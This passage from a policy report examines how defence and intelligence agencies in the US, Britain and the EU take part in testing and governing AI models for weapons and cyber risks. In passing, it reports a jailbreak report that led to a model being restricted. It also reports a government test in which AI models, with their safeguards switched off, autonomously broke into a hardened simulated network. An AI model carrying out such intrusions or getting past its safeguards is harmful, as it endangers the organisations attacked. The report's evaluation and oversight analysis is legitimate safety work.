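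Dstl played an active part in the Salisbury response because it had a clear duty, its own staff and a result that changed what ministers did. With little new planning, the same scientists could probably help after an AI-assisted attack. Their ability to help before one is less certain, because it depends on how often the institute sends them a model's answers to check.

### Why the EU leaves national security to its members

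The European Union can act only where its member states have given it powers in the treaties. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments wanted to keep control of their intelligence agencies and secrets even as they merged much of their economic law. Another treaty lets any member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

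EU law can apply to measures taken for national security. In October 2020, when Britain was still following EU rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telephone companies send customers' data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. The law applied because the companies were handling the data, and a government could not avoid it merely by citing national security.

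The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, follows the same division. It mainly regulates products sold in the EU's single market. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The Act does not cover an army's targeting system built only for war, but if a company also sells that system to civilian customers, the civilian version has to comply.

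The exclusion is less of an obstacle to preventing misuse than it seems, because a terrorist who wants help with a virus will probably use a commercial model, and the company that sells it has to follow the Act. However, the EU has no way to order a national intelligence service to look for the terrorist or explain what it knows.

### How the AI Office handles weapons and cyber risks

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

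A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It requires every developer to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer sets limits on how much risk it will accept, tests whether the model stays within them, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. In many cases it must also bring in independent testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does so.

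The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, a subject that the American Super Intelligence Force was still discussing in November 2026. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, which could be long after a well-hidden attack.

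The AI Office has powers that Britain's institute lacks. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement against these developers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office has difficulty knowing whether a developer's tests are any good. It is a civilian regulator, and outside experts supply much of its technical help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on testing, including separate contracts for weapons and cyber risks. A scientific panel of independent experts can also warn the office about a dangerous model. These outside experts may know a great deal about biology or hacking, but most have no access to secret weapons research. The code also lets developers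 remove information from their reports if national security law requires it. An American company that had tested a model with the NNSA might therefore have to withhold the most useful results from the office.

### What help member states can give

Member states have most of the defence and intelligence resources that the AI Office lacks. France has nuclear weapons, a large foreign intelligence service and military laboratories. In early 2025 it set up a national institute for evaluating AI, directed jointly by its economy ministry and the secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister. This is the closest arrangement in the EU to Britain's. France could share its findings with the AI Office, but the Commission could not force it to reveal secrets. Member states can also work directly with countries outside the EU. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on advanced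 AI in June 2026, which the AI Security Institute lists among its publications.

The AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, is the regular channel for advising the Commission on applying the EU's AI Act. The representatives usually come from economic or technology ministries or regulators. A government can ask its intelligence service to brief its representative, but the Act does not require it.

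The EU has an Intelligence and Situation Centre, which writes assessments for its diplomats and leaders. It runs no agents and intercepts no messages, so it depends on reports that national services choose to send. Those services are cautious because information shared with 27 governments is more likely to leak. The centre could warn the AI Office about a foreign group trying to misuse models, but the AI Act does not require it to. As far as is publicly known, it plays only a nominal role in governing AI misuse.

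Cooperation on cyberattacks is better developed. National response teams exchange technical information through a network supported by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under a law that took effect in 2025, a member state can also ask for help from a reserve of private security companies that the EU has hired in advance. Both arrangements can be used without knowing whether the attacker used AI.

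After a physical attack, a member state could ask for medical supplies, decontamination teams and other aid through the EU's civil protection system. The treaties also commit the EU and its members to help a country hit by a terrorist attack, with military resources if governments make them available. Each government decides what to send and keeps command of its own troops. A country that needed a military laboratory to identify an unfamiliar nerve agent would probably do better to ask France or another government directly than to wait for the EU to find one.

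## What separates active from nominal participation across the cases

The table scores the defence and intelligence agencies in all eight cases. "No" means public records exist but do not show the marker. "Unknown" means secrecy or missing records prevent a score. An agency needs three markers to count as active.

| Case | Agency | Duty | Resources | Product | Rehearsal | Influence | Rating | Reason |
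|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Defense Department, planning before 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Active (3) | Plans, laboratories and exercises, but no budget for helping civilians |
| Pandemics | Defense Department, Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Active (4) | Officers bought vaccines and organised delivery |
| Pandemics | National Center for Medical Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Active (3) | Its own analysts and warnings |
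| Nuclear terrorism | Armed forces | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Active (3) | Standing units that train for the task |
| Nuclear terrorism | Intelligence agencies | General only | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal (1) | Threat assessments, with little else on record |
| Cyberattacks | NSA and ODNI, SolarWinds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Active (4) | Reports, technical advice and help in naming Russia |
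| Cyberattacks | Armed forces, help for civilians | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Nominal (2) | Exercises, but no staff set aside |
| Cyberattacks | NSA, software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Active (4) | Finds flaws and runs the secretariat |
| Encryption standards | NSA | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Active (3) | Changed standards while formally an adviser |
| AI model testing | NSA | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Active (3) | A dedicated centre with classified results |
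| AI model testing | Rest of the Defense Department, ODNI, CIA | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal (0) | Consulted at most |
| Covered frontier models | NSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Active (3) | Its director decides, but no designation is public |
| Planning bodies | All agencies, 2022 Act | No | No | No | No | No | Nominal (0) | Coordination only |
| Planning bodies | Defense Department and ODNI, 2026 bodies | Yes | No | No | No | No | Nominal (1) | Reports not due until 2027 |
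| Britain and the EU | GCHQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Active (3) | Staff, guidance and tools |
| Britain and the EU | Ministry of Defence, MI6 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal (0) | Ministers and MI6's chief mention the work without details |
| Britain and the EU | EU Intelligence and Situation Centre | No | No | No | No | No | Nominal (0) | The AI Act gives it no task |

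Staff and money best separate the active entries from the nominal ones. Nine of the ten active entries have them, and no nominal entry is known to have them. A duty is a weaker sign of active participation, because two nominal entries also have one. The public record shows influence in only four entries, all from the older fields, and no rehearsal in any AI entry.

The scoring method produces part of this pattern, because an agency without staff has fewer ways to reach three markers. It is harder to explain why some agencies assign staff to this work and others do not.

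### Whether the task fits the agency's mission

Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* offers one answer. It argues that agencies fight for work that serves their "essence", meaning the dominant group's view of what the agency's missions and capabilities should be. They tend to neglect other work or try to give it away.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies usually want control over their own work more than they want to grow. A reader's review on Goodreads gives two of his examples. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement and organised crime because he feared such work would corrupt his agents or weaken the bureau's focus. In 1947 the army supported a separate air force so that its flying branch would not overwhelm the rest of the army. Wilson also thought agency heads were wary of joint ventures, which would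 help explain why so many coordinating teams in these cases struggled to borrow staff.

The NSA's work on covered frontier models fits this explanation best, because the benchmark measures hacking, which is already central to the agency's work. Wilson's book suggests why the benchmark is limited to hacking. As davekasten explains in a review of the book, official goals such as promoting long-term security are too vague to guide staff, so the agency's culture shapes their work instead. An agency told to deal with dangerous AI will therefore probably start with the danger it already understands.

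The same explanation accounts for what the Defense Department leaves out. NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), orders a training curriculum, shared data and a test range for national security uses of AI. It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers faults in AI systems and attacks on them, so it would not cover a virus that someone made with a model's help.

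Operation Warp Speed counts against Halperin's explanation, because vaccinating civilians is far from what most officers joined the army to do. The operation did involve buying and moving supplies, which is ordinary army work. But if any skill an agency has counts as part of its mission, the explanation fits almost every case and predicts very little.

### Legal duties and deadlines

Duty is one of the five markers, so a fair test of a specific duty is whether it leads to any of the other four. Executive Order 14409 is the best example, since the White House announced the framework for developers on schedule.

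The AI Futures Steering Committee also had a deadline, and it had a stronger legal basis because Congress created it. Three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign that it existed. The NSA's record on encryption also fits this explanation poorly, but for the opposite reason. Congress reduced the agency to an advisory role in 1987, yet it continued to shape civilian standards for decades.

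The order probably worked better because it called for one technical product from agencies that already had specialists. The law on the Steering Committee assigned very senior officers a wide-ranging study and gave them no staff. The White House also wanted the framework quickly. Nobody could have sued to speed up the work, because the order creates no enforceable rights and depends on available money. Duties imposed by a president can also end quickly, as the NNSA's duty to test models for nuclear risks did when Trump rescinded NSM-25.

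### Secrets and rewards

An agency may also take part because it alone knows something that others need. Naming the Russian service behind the SolarWinds intrusion, for example, probably required secret intelligence. Testing Claude for nuclear risks also depended on secrets, although these belonged to the NNSA, a civilian agency.

Chemical and biological testing is the main exception. The Defense Department has long studied chemical and biological weapons, yet NSM-25 gave it only a consulting role. An agency with secret knowledge can contribute it only if someone asks and the agency can spare the people who have it.

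Rewards better explain the NSA's enthusiasm. The agency helps run the process that decides whether it can keep its own hacking tools, and it wants access to every AI model. The National Guard's Civil Support Teams are harder to explain this way, because they exist to help governors and local officials, which does little for a war overseas.

Rewards may also stop motivating the rest of the Defense Department. Now that NSPM-11 directs it to buy the newest models quickly, it has less reason to volunteer to test whether those models would help a terrorist.

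### Whether a crisis has begun

Operation Warp Speed is the strongest evidence that a crisis can turn a supporting agency into a leading one. Within weeks the army was doing work it had hardly planned for.

However, the armed forces have kept units ready for a nuclear attack that has never happened, so an agency can be active without a crisis. The alarm over Anthropic's models in June 2026 also did not visibly give the intelligence agencies a leading role. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the restriction, which was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The Commerce Department acted because it already had export controls it could use, just as the army already had contracting officers in 2020. In a crisis, the lead seems to go to whichever agency already has a usable power or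 a trained workforce, whether or not the plan names it.

How well the work fits an agency's mission explains more of the differences in participation across the table than any other factor, and a duty to deliver one specific product seems to help. But the NSA's work on hacking combines a suitable mission, a legal duty, secret knowledge and an obvious reward, so these cases cannot show how much each factor matters.

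### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, and 14 of the 17 entries are American. The NSA appears in five of the ten active entries, so some of the apparent pattern may reflect one unusual agency.

Which cases count as active also depends on the threshold. If an agency needed four markers to qualify, only three entries would remain, none of them concerning AI: Warp Speed, the SolarWinds response and the NSA's work on software flaws.

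Secret work could move several scores in the other direction. Hickok notes that outsiders cannot obtain the NSA's benchmark or its results through freedom of information requests.

### The role to expect in each kind of attack

For cyberattacks, the NSA and GCHQ will very probably take an active part in testing models and warning defenders. In one example of such testing, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

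The NCSC, the defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the network's security design, which made the public test more realistic, and then published its own advice on the result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. He also warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended.

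The armed forces will probably remain nominal participants in helping victims of cyberattacks, because their specialists have to defend the military's own networks. Confidence in this is moderate, since the best evidence is almost ten years old.

The armed forces will very likely have an active role in planning for nuclear terrorism, mainly in disabling a device and helping survivors, because they already have units for this. The NNSA will probably keep testing models for nuclear knowledge, but confidence is only moderate now that its public duty to do so has ended and the government has fallen out with Anthropic. The intelligence agencies will presumably watch for plots abroad, largely out of public view.

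For biological attacks, the Defense Department will most likely plan mainly for its own forces, lend laboratories to civilians, and leave model testing to CAISI. If an engineered virus started to spread, the department would probably take on a much larger role in buying and moving supplies, and would improvise much of it. Confidence in these forecasts is moderate. The Super Intelligence Force's subjects include biosecurity and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times, so its report could lead to firmer duties.

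The role of defence and intelligence agencies is hardest to predict for chemical attacks, and confidence is low. Military laboratories and response teams would almost certainly help identify a nerve agent and clean it up, as Dstl and British troops did in Salisbury. Their role in planning for an attack is much less certain, since even NSM-25 named no lead agency for classified chemical tests.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover

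These expectations assume that private companies will keep building frontier models much as they do now. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted instead that some form of government project to build AGI would be under way by "late 26/27/28".

He did not think this required nationalisation. The companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

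His main argument is that a private company probably cannot stop a determined Chinese intelligence operation from stealing its models without extensive help from American agencies, including staff vetting and guarded data centres. He also argues that no chief executive should personally control something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, and that competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous stage. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He expected Washington to react late and then dramatically, as it did to Covid-19, perhaps after a model helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or after Chinese spies were found to have infiltrated the laboratories.

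Events have moved some way towards those triggers. In the Zero Energy simulation, a model broke into a well-protected network on its own. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the leading American developers' security was at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. The report described weak defences rather than a known theft. Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

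The takeover has not happened, as far as anyone outside government can tell. The companies have not merged, Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and CBS News reports that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. NSPM-11's security partnerships with developers are a small version of the help Aschenbrenner thought essential.

His prediction has another two years to run, so it is too early to call it wrong. But the Covid comparison supports him less than he suggests, because Warp Speed left the drug companies in private hands and the military's role was temporary. A government AGI project by the end of 2028 seems unlikely, though a proven theft of a leading model would make it considerably more plausible.

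### Partial control and civilian leadership

Other writers think the government already controls the release of models without owning the companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to the June limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and to the administration's approval of a wider launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but people in both parties share the complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

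The NSA has a real but limited part in this control. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the agency's assessment and may never hear the result. But the Commerce Department held the stronger power, which was to restrict a model. Partial government control therefore describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does, but this does not show that the security agencies are in charge.

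A third group wants civilians to lead. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that developers could give CAISI their models a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It feared that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

CAISI's troubles since then make civilian leadership look fragile in testing, but it is more secure in law enforcement. In the June order, the White House told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, and the Justice Department later formed a task force to coordinate such cases. The most likely arrangement over the next year or two is that civilian departments keep the power to restrict models and prosecute users, while the NSA assesses how well the models can hack. This forecast carries moderate confidence because one presidential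 order could change the arrangement.
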